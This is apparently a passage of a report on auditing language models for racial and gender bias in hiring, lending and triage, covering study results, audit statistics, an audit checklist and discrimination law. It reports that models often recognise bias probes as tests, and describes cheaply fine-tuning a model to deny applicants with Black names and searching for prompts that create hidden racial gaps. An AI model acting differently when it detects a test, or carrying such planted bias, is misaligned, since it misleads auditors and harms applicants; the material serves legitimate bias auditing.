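Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also appears in fields where a biased decision could break the law. They put Lukk's 40 names on fictitious files from hiring, lending and emergency triage, with 12 files from each field. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 40,726 requests in all. The models rated single files, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four files at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings, whereas Lukk had required a strict order.

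The 36 planned comparisons covered three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men). None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The main test, set before data collection, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference between the formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

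This doesn't mean every effect was zero. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in the hiring ratings and 0.045 higher in the lending ratings, about half the advantage Lukk found. A rough calculation from the published interval gives the lending result a p-value of about 0.002, which would be strong evidence if it were the only test. But the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among results reported as significant. With 36 tests, the strongest result needs a p-value below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, unless several others are strong too, and the lending result narrowly missed significance.

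As in Rozado's study, a file's position in the list mattered about as much as any demographic detail. The first of the four files ranked 0.11 places higher than it otherwise would have. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings, but the data are too imprecise to establish that position matters more.

### What a null result rules out

An audit that finds no bias may simply have been too small to detect it. For a yes-or-no decision, the smallest gap that an audit would usually detect is roughly

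2.8 × √(*f* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of matched files and *f* is the share of files whose outcome changes between versions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of passing it. With 1,000 files and a 6% flip rate, the smallest detectable gap is about 2.2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many files.

Running the same files repeatedly is no substitute for testing different ones, as in a test against expert decisions. Young and Matthews ran their own six pain cases many times. If a model has no bias, each case is equally likely to lean toward either patient, so the chance that all six lean the same way is 2/2⁶, or about 3%. That is the strongest result six cases can give, so no result could have remained statistically significant after correcting for the seven identities Young and Matthews compared with White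 men.

The table gives the smallest effect that Vohra and Ravikiran would usually have detected in each field's rankings. Lukk reported a ranking penalty of 0.067 places.

| Ranking test | Smallest detectable effect, in places |
|---|---|
| Hiring, original sample | 0.251 |
| Hiring, with 600 more groups of files | 0.074 |
| Lending | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.232 |

The original hiring test could easily have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found, so the researchers enlarged it after seeing the first results. They then ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen limit. They chose 0.067 places. In the enlarged sample, the difference between Black and White applicants was 0.008 places, and the 90% interval reached no further than 0.052 in either direction. The whole interval is inside the limit, so an effect as large as 0.067 is unlikely. (The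 interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method consists of two tests, one in each direction, with a 5% error rate each.)

They didn't enlarge the lending and triage rankings. A penalty nearly twice as large as the one Lukk found could go undetected in lending, and one more than three times as large could go undetected in triage. Even in hiring, the equivalence test covers only Black applicants, whereas the penalty Lukk found was for Asian applicants.

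Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by inserting four known disparities into the triage rankings. The method estimated the disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, 0.25 at 0.19, 0.10 at 0.08, and 0.05 at 0.03. The last two estimates were not distinguishable from zero. The method therefore detects large disparities but does not reliably detect ones as small as those in dispute. The check also tests only the statistics, because the analysis would recover an inserted disparity even if the applicants' names had no effect on the models' rankings.

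A large sample doesn't correct a mistake in an audit's design. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for some hiring files, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. The cause was a scheduling error that had put Black names on weaker files more often than White names. When they compared the same files under Black and White names, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. An auditor who tests a subset of files should check that it includes the same files for every group.

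### When the test is obvious

Lukk suggests several reasons why models split money equally between identical requests. They may recognise a bias test, respond to its resemblance to tests in their training data, or just be right to treat identical needs equally. Because the models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical requests gave different causes of need, Lukk concludes that equal splitting is specific to traits like race and gender. But the cause of a need can be a real reason to prefer one request, so this comparison doesn't establish that conclusion.

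As a better control, Vohra and Ravikiran included rankings in which the four files came from the same demographic group and differed only in a detail such as a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied these files every time, just as they did when only race differed. The ties can therefore be explained without assuming that the models are especially cautious about race.

The models may still have recognised both the racial and the hobby comparisons as tests. In a new session, the researchers showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked it to describe the purpose. The models described 89% of each kind as a test of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% of the disguised comparisons and none of the single files.

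A multiple-choice version of the question gave very different results. When the options included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose that option for 70% of disguised comparisons. They also chose it for 74% of comparisons with no demographic difference, so its presence probably prompted the answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test should ask an open-ended question.

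Ranking files that are identical except for the name reveals very little about how a model chooses between real people, who are never identical. Having the model judge each file in a separate request avoids this problem because the model can't compare them. If the institution needs a ranking, the auditor can use different files and rotate the names among them.

### Reconciling the two studies

Both studies found that names had little effect on average and that single ratings slightly favored Black applicants. Their ranking results differ, which could be due to differences in the models, the files or the rule on ties.

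Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these causes by running Lukk's original appeals on their own five models. Asian applicants came 0.064 places lower in rankings, close to Lukk's 0.067, and Black applicants scored 0.193 points higher in ratings. Both results agree in direction with Lukk's, but they don't confirm them because neither estimate is precise enough to exclude zero. If the reversal is real, something about charity appeals may cause it, and forcing a model to rank applicants it would rate equally may contribute.

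The two studies give an institution good reason to audit a model in the format and with the settings it plans to use. A model that rates applicants fairly hasn't been shown to rank them fairly, and neither study supports a general rule that ratings help minorities and rankings harm them. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly turned reasoning off, but when they turned it on for two models, the advantage for Black applicants in the hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

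### Names are only one cue

A real file can reveal a person's group in many ways, and a model may respond differently to each. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) compared four cues to a person's race across 14.8 million prompts. In these prompts, the person asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. The cue was a first name, a direct statement of race, an earlier conversation with a chatbot, or African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans.

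The study tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues for race gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and the other White users. An auditor who picked a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time, and about the direction of the gender gap 23% of the time.

Some cues signal race much more weakly than others. When Tonneau and colleagues had the models guess each user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of users who said they were Black. It identified between 9% and 36% of those with names common among Black Americans, depending on the list of names, and fewer than 2% from earlier conversations. A finding of no bias by name could therefore mean that the model is fair, or that it mostly didn't connect the names with race.

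A cue can also affect a model's answers for reasons other than the group it signals. OLMo 2, an open model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. It was presumably responding to the grammar. An applicant who loses out because of dialect is harmed whether or not the model infers race, but if it doesn't, hiding the applicant's race wouldn't help.

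These prompts were requests for advice and contained no application to judge, so the size of the effects may not carry over to an assessor model. The dialect comparison was also less balanced than the others, because it set a Black dialect against standard English, which people of every race use. Still, any audit should use cues that appear in the institution's files, and the auditor should report the result for each cue separately, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

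Neighbourhood is a common cue in lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each, keeping the applicant's finances the same but changing the location to a mostly White area of the same city region with similar incomes. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents in the area but not the applicant's race.

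Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-area version of an application more often than the White-area version in every combination of state and group, by an average of 12 percentage points. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York. Mistral 7B had an average gap of only 0.6 points, but its reasons for denial differed between the two versions, which an audit of approvals alone would have missed. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area ones. An applicant who is given "Other" as a reason doesn't know what to change, whereas one denied because of debt can try to reduce it.

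The gaps are probably larger than a lender would see. The prompt included the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out, and the public records contain no credit scores, so the models had little else to base their decisions on. Agarwal and colleagues also used small models and a different prompt format from the one the models were trained on. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

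### Adding realistic detail

Many audits use a short, clean prompt, but an employer's real prompt may contain several pages about the company and the job. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this difference affects the results. They gave models about 110 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and sex, and told the models in four ways not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally.

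The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models reasoned before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

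The gap stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause. A stricter standard might matter because it puts more candidates close to the cutoff, where a slight preference can change the answer, but the study didn't test this explanation.

Wording does seem to matter in other models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advertisement sometimes gave non-White candidates an advantage, while coded language about cultural fit sometimes put them at a disadvantage. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Meta result, since deleting a few phrases is a smaller change than rewriting an advertisement.

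The models that Karvonen and Marks tested are out of date, and current models may have a smaller gap or none. Their experiment is still a strong reason not to rely on a vendor's audit, because the vendor probably didn't use the employer's own prompt. An employer should run the audit with its real job description and cutoff, and repeat it when either changes substantially.

### Removing the signal inside the model

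Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias by changing what happens inside the open models. As a model reads a file, each of its layers represents every fragment of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts that signalled a Black person and over texts that signalled a White person. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction, *u*, along which the model separates the groups. They then moved every fragment to the midpoint, *b*, on that direction:

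*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original list of numbers and *v*·*u* is its position along the direction. If texts about Black people average 2 and texts about White people average 6, the midpoint is 4, so every fragment gets the value 4 and the rest of its information stays the same. The researchers did this for race and sex in every layer.

The remaining gap was usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The correction also worked when a college was the only clue to race, even though the researchers had found the direction using separate texts that signalled race in other ways. In that test, the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory.

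Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. This is a small drop, but the test doesn't measure whether the corrected model still picks the better candidates, so an employer would have to check that separately. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial services don't normally have, and it corrects bias only for traits someone has thought to look for. The study compared only Black candidates with White candidates, and men with women.

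### Equal decisions and unequal internal signals

Some models treat groups equally without any correction but still represent them differently internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Bank of England researchers, studied this in Gemma 3 12B. The model judged 1,500 pairs of fictitious mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name.

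Inside the model, the average difference between the two sets of applications grew through nearly all of the 48 layers, then almost disappeared in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it and added it back to the middle layers. In 32 approved applications with White names, shifting the model's activations toward those for Black names turned almost every approval into a denial at the highest strength. Shifting the activations for Black names toward those for White names had little effect. Qwen 2.5 14B was most sensitive in the opposite direction, so the pattern varies between models.

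The researchers conclude that testing decisions alone isn't enough, because a change to the model or prompt could cause the hidden bias to affect decisions. In one further experiment, they retrained a tiny part of Gemma on 500 pairs of applications to deny people with Black names, for less than a dollar. In another, a second model searched for instructions that would produce a racial gap without mentioning race. Its two most successful prompts led to approval rates of 38% against 10%, and 24% against 3%.

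These experiments show that someone who wants a biased model can easily make one. They are weaker evidence that an honest lender would do so by accident. The two prompts with the largest gaps included an instruction to take the applicant's name into account, which an honest lender would have no reason to include. The other two prompts from the search didn't mention names, and their gaps were about 8 and 2 points.

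The amplified signal is also hard to interpret. At the highest strength, the researchers added 40 times the average difference between the groups, which wouldn't happen in normal use. As a check, they repeated the experiment with names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions changed. But the difference between those names was much smaller, so multiplying it by the same number produced a weaker signal. A random signal of equal strength would have been a better comparison.

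The internal signal does no harm to applicants if decisions stay equal. A model has to represent some difference between names to use them at all, and a fair human assessor also knows the stereotypes attached to them. The signal matters because decisions may become unequal when something changes. Llama 3.1 8B treated Black and White names equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's test, but had gaps of up to 20.6 points when Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood. The two tests also differed in other ways, including whether the file contained a credit score, so the neighbourhood may not be the only reason for the different results.

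Agarwal and colleagues found those gaps without looking inside the model. For most institutions, testing more cues and more realistic prompts is therefore a better use of time than inspecting internal signals. Inspection is more useful to developers and to institutions that run their own open models, because they could use a strong signal for some trait to choose which tests to run next.

### An audit specification

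An institution could give the following instructions to its own staff or to an outside auditor.

1. Test the complete system, with the model version, prompt, documents, reasoning setting, output format and cutoff that staff will use.
2. Before collecting data, write down the main comparisons and the smallest gap that would matter, and calculate how many different files it takes to detect that gap. To detect a gap of 1 percentage point when 6% of decisions flip, the audit needs about 4,700 files.
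3. Use real files where possible, including many near the cutoff. Include some clearly unqualified applicants, as Yashwant and colleagues do, to find out whether a demographic detail can wrongly promote someone.
4. Signal each group in at least two ways that occur in the institution's files, with several names per group, and report each cue separately. Add an automated search for features that nobody thought to test.
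5. If the model will judge files singly, put each version in a separate request. If it will rank them, use different files, rotate the names and positions, and include comparisons within one group to measure noise.
6. Run the unchanged files twice to measure how often the verdict changes by chance.
7. Plant a disparity of the size that matters and confirm that the analysis finds it. Then remove a real qualification and confirm that the verdict changes. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3 lowered its score from 72 to 60 but still shortlisted the applicant every time.
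8. Check that every group had the same files, in the full sample and in any part of it that the auditor analyses separately.
9. Report the gap with its interval, the flips in each direction, the number of comparisons, and any differences in the stated reasons. If the interval includes a gap large enough to matter, report the result as inconclusive, even if it isn't statistically significant.

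## What the law requires before and after deployment

Discrimination law generally applies to a decision regardless of the tool used to make it. An employer that rejects someone because of race breaks the same law whether a manager or a model screened the résumé. Newer laws add duties for automated tools, and a few require testing. As of December 2026, these testing duties are weaker than seemed likely two years earlier, because the European Union has postponed its rules and Colorado repealed its original law before it took effect.

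### Two kinds of discrimination

The more obvious kind of discrimination is treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. US lawyers call this disparate treatment, and European lawyers call it direct discrimination. For example, a model might shortlist a résumé with a man's name and reject the same résumé with a woman's name.

An institution can also discriminate through a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without adequate justification. This is called disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in Europe. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the standard example, the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly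 related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still held that the requirements were unlawful under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work.

An assessor model can apply the same rule to every applicant and still disadvantage some groups. If an employer's prompt tells it to mark down any career gap longer than six months, women who stopped work to raise children and people who have been seriously ill will lose more points than other applicants.

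A matched-application test gives good evidence of disparate treatment, but it would miss the rule about career gaps because both versions of the file contain the same gap. To find that problem, the employer has to compare how often the model shortlists real men and real women. A difference in those rates doesn't prove disparate treatment, since it can also come from differences in the applicants' qualifications.

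A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps, and each needs different evidence. The applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity, for example by comparing shortlists made with and without the rule on gaps. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The best evidence is that people with higher scores later did the job better. Agreement with expert recruiters is weaker evidence, because the recruiters may value the same irrelevant things. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

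Intent is a harder concept to apply to a model. A matched-application test can show that a name changed the decision, but not that anybody intended it to. It is unclear how courts will treat an employer that didn't know names were affecting its model's decisions. An employer that has seen the test result and keeps using the model will have a much weaker excuse.

### The federal memo of June 2026

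The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, advises the government on the law. On 9 June 2026 it told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional.

The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to take race into account. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which White firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and the Supreme Court ruled that doing so was discrimination. The office concludes that unequal results should matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose,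 while an applicant would have to prove that an alternative does less harm and works equally well, taking its cost into account. On this reading, an employer could probably defend most screening models by saying that they save recruiters' time.

The memo is neither a court ruling nor a new law, and it binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Another law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), tells employers that they can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. According to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, the EEOC had already stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact on 30 September 2025. Applicants can therefore sue, but they can't expect the EEOC to investigate such complaints for them.

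The memo also leaves out age discrimination, because the Constitution doesn't protect age as it protects race. The omission matters because the most consistent finding of recent hiring audits of language models is a preference for younger applicants.

Supporters of the DOJ memo say the doctrine punishes companies for bias they never intended. The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, says the memo "clears the way for a true meritocracy". Legal scholars and lawyers expect someone to use the memo's arguments to ask the Supreme Court to reconsider the doctrine.

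Several states have moved the other way. DCI Consulting counts four that recently wrote disparate impact into their own laws. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance on 17 September, saying that the doctrine remains valid under state and federal law. Since January, Illinois has required employers to tell people about certain uses of AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer that hires nationwide would take a risk by stopping its measurement of results by group.

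### Who has to test, and when

The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rules | Who must test | What they must test | When | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The system's provider | Accuracy, robustness and possible bias | Before release, then monitoring; from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring | An entry in an EU database, but not the full results |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer or employment agency, through an independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Within the year before use; enforced since July 2023 | A summary of the results |
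| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No general testing duty | – | Other duties start on 1 January 2027 | – |
| US federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | Expected performance in real use, and effects on people's rights | Before use, then monitoring; agencies had until April 2026 to comply | An entry in a public inventory, but not the full results |

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit assessment, public benefits and assistance to judges. It doesn't list research ethics review or research grants. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system released before the relevant date has to comply only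 if its design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether a hiring tool built on a language model and released before the deadline has to comply may depend on whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant change.

The provider is normally the company that puts the system on the market. But an institution that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for judging job applicants can become the provider, and is then responsible for the testing. Under the amended law, the chatbot's developer has to help by sharing documentation, disclosing known faults and giving access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An institution that ignored such a statement would have to test the model without the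 developer's help.

Of the listed uses, only biometric ones currently involve an outside body in checking compliance. Providers of systems for the other uses check their own compliance. They must also monitor their systems after release, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

One part of the amendment, the new Article 4a, already applies. To compare results by ethnicity or disability, an institution needs personal data that European law normally forbids it to process. Article 4a lets providers and users of AI process such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must keep the data under strict security and delete it afterwards. An employer that can find a bias by changing invented names probably can't justify collecting applicants' real ethnicity for that test. It has a better case when it is looking for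 a neutral rule that harms one group, because that test requires the results of real applicants.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to conduct annual impact assessments. Its replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law mostly requires notice to the people affected, record-keeping and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Elon Musk's xAI had sued in April to block the 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined the suit. xAI argued that making AI systems avoid unequal effects forces a company to express the state's views, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. The suit could still delay the new law, according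 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies when AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, so it should cover a model that largely decides veterans' disability claims. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who oversee it, and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model must test it another way, such as by sending it cases and studying the answers. Senior officials can waive these requirements. Agencies had a year to comply, so the memorandum came too late to stop the grant and contract reviews of spring 2025.

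### What New York City's audit measures

New York City's law is the most specific of the four. An employer can't use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out what the audit must contain. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

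impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a model shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

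A model can get a perfect ratio even if it chooses applicants badly. Suppose it picks 20% of 1,000 men and 20% of 1,000 women at random. The ratio is 1.0, but if the employer runs the model again, only about 40 of the 200 men on the first shortlist will be on the second. Gaps in the model's knowledge may not affect the ratio either. For example, a model that doesn't recognise the new name of a professional certificate may reject men and women with that certificate equally often.

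Pooled data can also hide a disparity at one employer. Employers using the same tool can rely on a shared audit if they contributed their own data or are using the tool for the first time. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 500 men and 500 women. The first shortlists 100 men and 60 women, and the second shortlists 60 men and 100 women. The combined ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's is 1.0, but at the first employer it is 0.6. This could easily happen with a language model, because each employer may write its own prompt.

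Many employers may not need an audit. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet these criteria. An employer could say that its recruiters treat the model's score as one factor among several, even if they nearly always follow it.

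### How well New York City enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These potential violations were unproven, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

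The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, and it testified that it had not received many. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

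The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints. Mills reports that the department has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines, but does not name any company that has paid one. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day. A new city law, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

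### The Workday case

In 2023, Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, which sells human-resources software to other companies. Other applicants have since joined the case. They allege that Workday's screening tools reject Black, disabled and older applicants more often, and they later added claims of sex discrimination. One of the tools is Candidate Skills Match, which rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Others came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

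On 22 June 2026 the federal judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims against Workday to go ahead, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law didn't cover out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. Lin held that the law could apply because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, a company that screens applicants for an employer can be directly liable for its own part in the process.

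Lin also let an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer pursue a disability claim. The applicant alleges that the tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and use them to screen people out. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the applicants hadn't followed the procedure for adding it, and did not decide whether that claim is true.

Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools don't make hiring decisions. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company says the tools look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment but is a weaker one to a claim of disparate impact, because a tool that uses only work history can still mark people down for a gap caused by cancer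 treatment. The applicants still have to prove that Workday's tools do this.

Workday also says that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. The applicants asked to see the data, but on 29 May a magistrate judge denied the request. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet didn't remove that protection. The magistrate judge did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire.

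No court has yet decided whether the tools cause unequal results, whether the employers could justify them, or how much of the responsibility is Workday's. Whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law is also disputed. Lin ruled that they can, and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*., but a higher court could still disagree. Lin has provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, and People of Color in Tech (2026) reports that Workday itself speculated the collective could include hundreds of millions of people.

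### Eightfold and Meta

Two newer suits rely on different laws. Applicants sued Eightfold AI in January 2026, alleging that it collects data about people from sources such as social media and scores their chances of success in a job. According to Mills, they argue that the scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants have a right to know about them and challenge them. They don't allege discrimination. If they win, applicants could correct false entries in their files without first showing that the errors harmed a whole group.

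In July, 26 former employees sued Meta over its mass layoffs. They say the company used AI-powered software that relied on measures such as productivity and how much people used AI tools, which put those on medical leave at a disadvantage. Meta replied that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" (Claims Journal, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions*, 2026).

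None of these three cases is known to be about a general-purpose language model. Workday's and Eightfold's products match and score applicants, and the public accounts of the Meta suit don't identify the software. The humanities grants case did involve ChatGPT, but the judge based the decision on how officials had used protected characteristics. Lawyers will probably apply the Workday rulings to language models, because the legal questions don't depend on how a tool works. Proving a case may be easier in one respect, because if the employer has to reveal its prompt, an applicant's expert can run matched files through a public model.

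### Whether the law should require audits

The best argument for mandatory audits is that applicants can't test for bias themselves. Each person sees one rejection and may not know that a model was involved. Experts cited by Claims Journal say this is one reason there have been so few lawsuits. Voluntary testing doesn't solve the problem, because a company can announce that it tests for bias but keep the results privileged, as Workday has done. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes New York City's law as one of the first in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms.

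Employers object to the cost. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly complains that the documentation demands in the EEOC's older guidelines for validating employment tests discourage employers from trying new methods. Those guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study.

Having the model judge two versions of 4,700 files would cost around $200 at Purdue's price of about two cents per statement. Auditors' and experts' time costs much more, and a study of whether high scorers perform better at work can take years. A small employer might reasonably share that study with others that hire for the same job, while testing its own prompt separately.

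The worry that audits could push employers toward racial balancing applies mainly to audits that measure group ratios. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may be tempted to raise one group's scores until the ratio rises, which would itself be discrimination. A matched-application test creates much less of this pressure because a model passes it by ignoring the name, as a colour-blind rule would also require. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before using it, which favours auditing a model before deployment.

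A required audit can also give false assurance. A manager who sees a published ratio of 1.0 may conclude that the tool is sound, even though it could be choosing at random. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the law makes it more likely by calling such a narrow calculation a "bias audit". The published summary would be much more informative if it had to include matched-application results, the rate at which verdicts change on a second run, and the errors found by experts.

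Lawmakers would still have to choose how much to specify. A fixed measure lets applicants and regulators compare employers, but vendors can tune their products to it. The EU's broader duty can fit many kinds of decision, but it gives providers a lot of discretion over their tests and doesn't require them to publish the full results. Both approaches need a regulator that can recognise a poor audit. New York City's department missed most of the potential problems in its 32 reviews, and a matched-application test is harder to check than a table of ratios.
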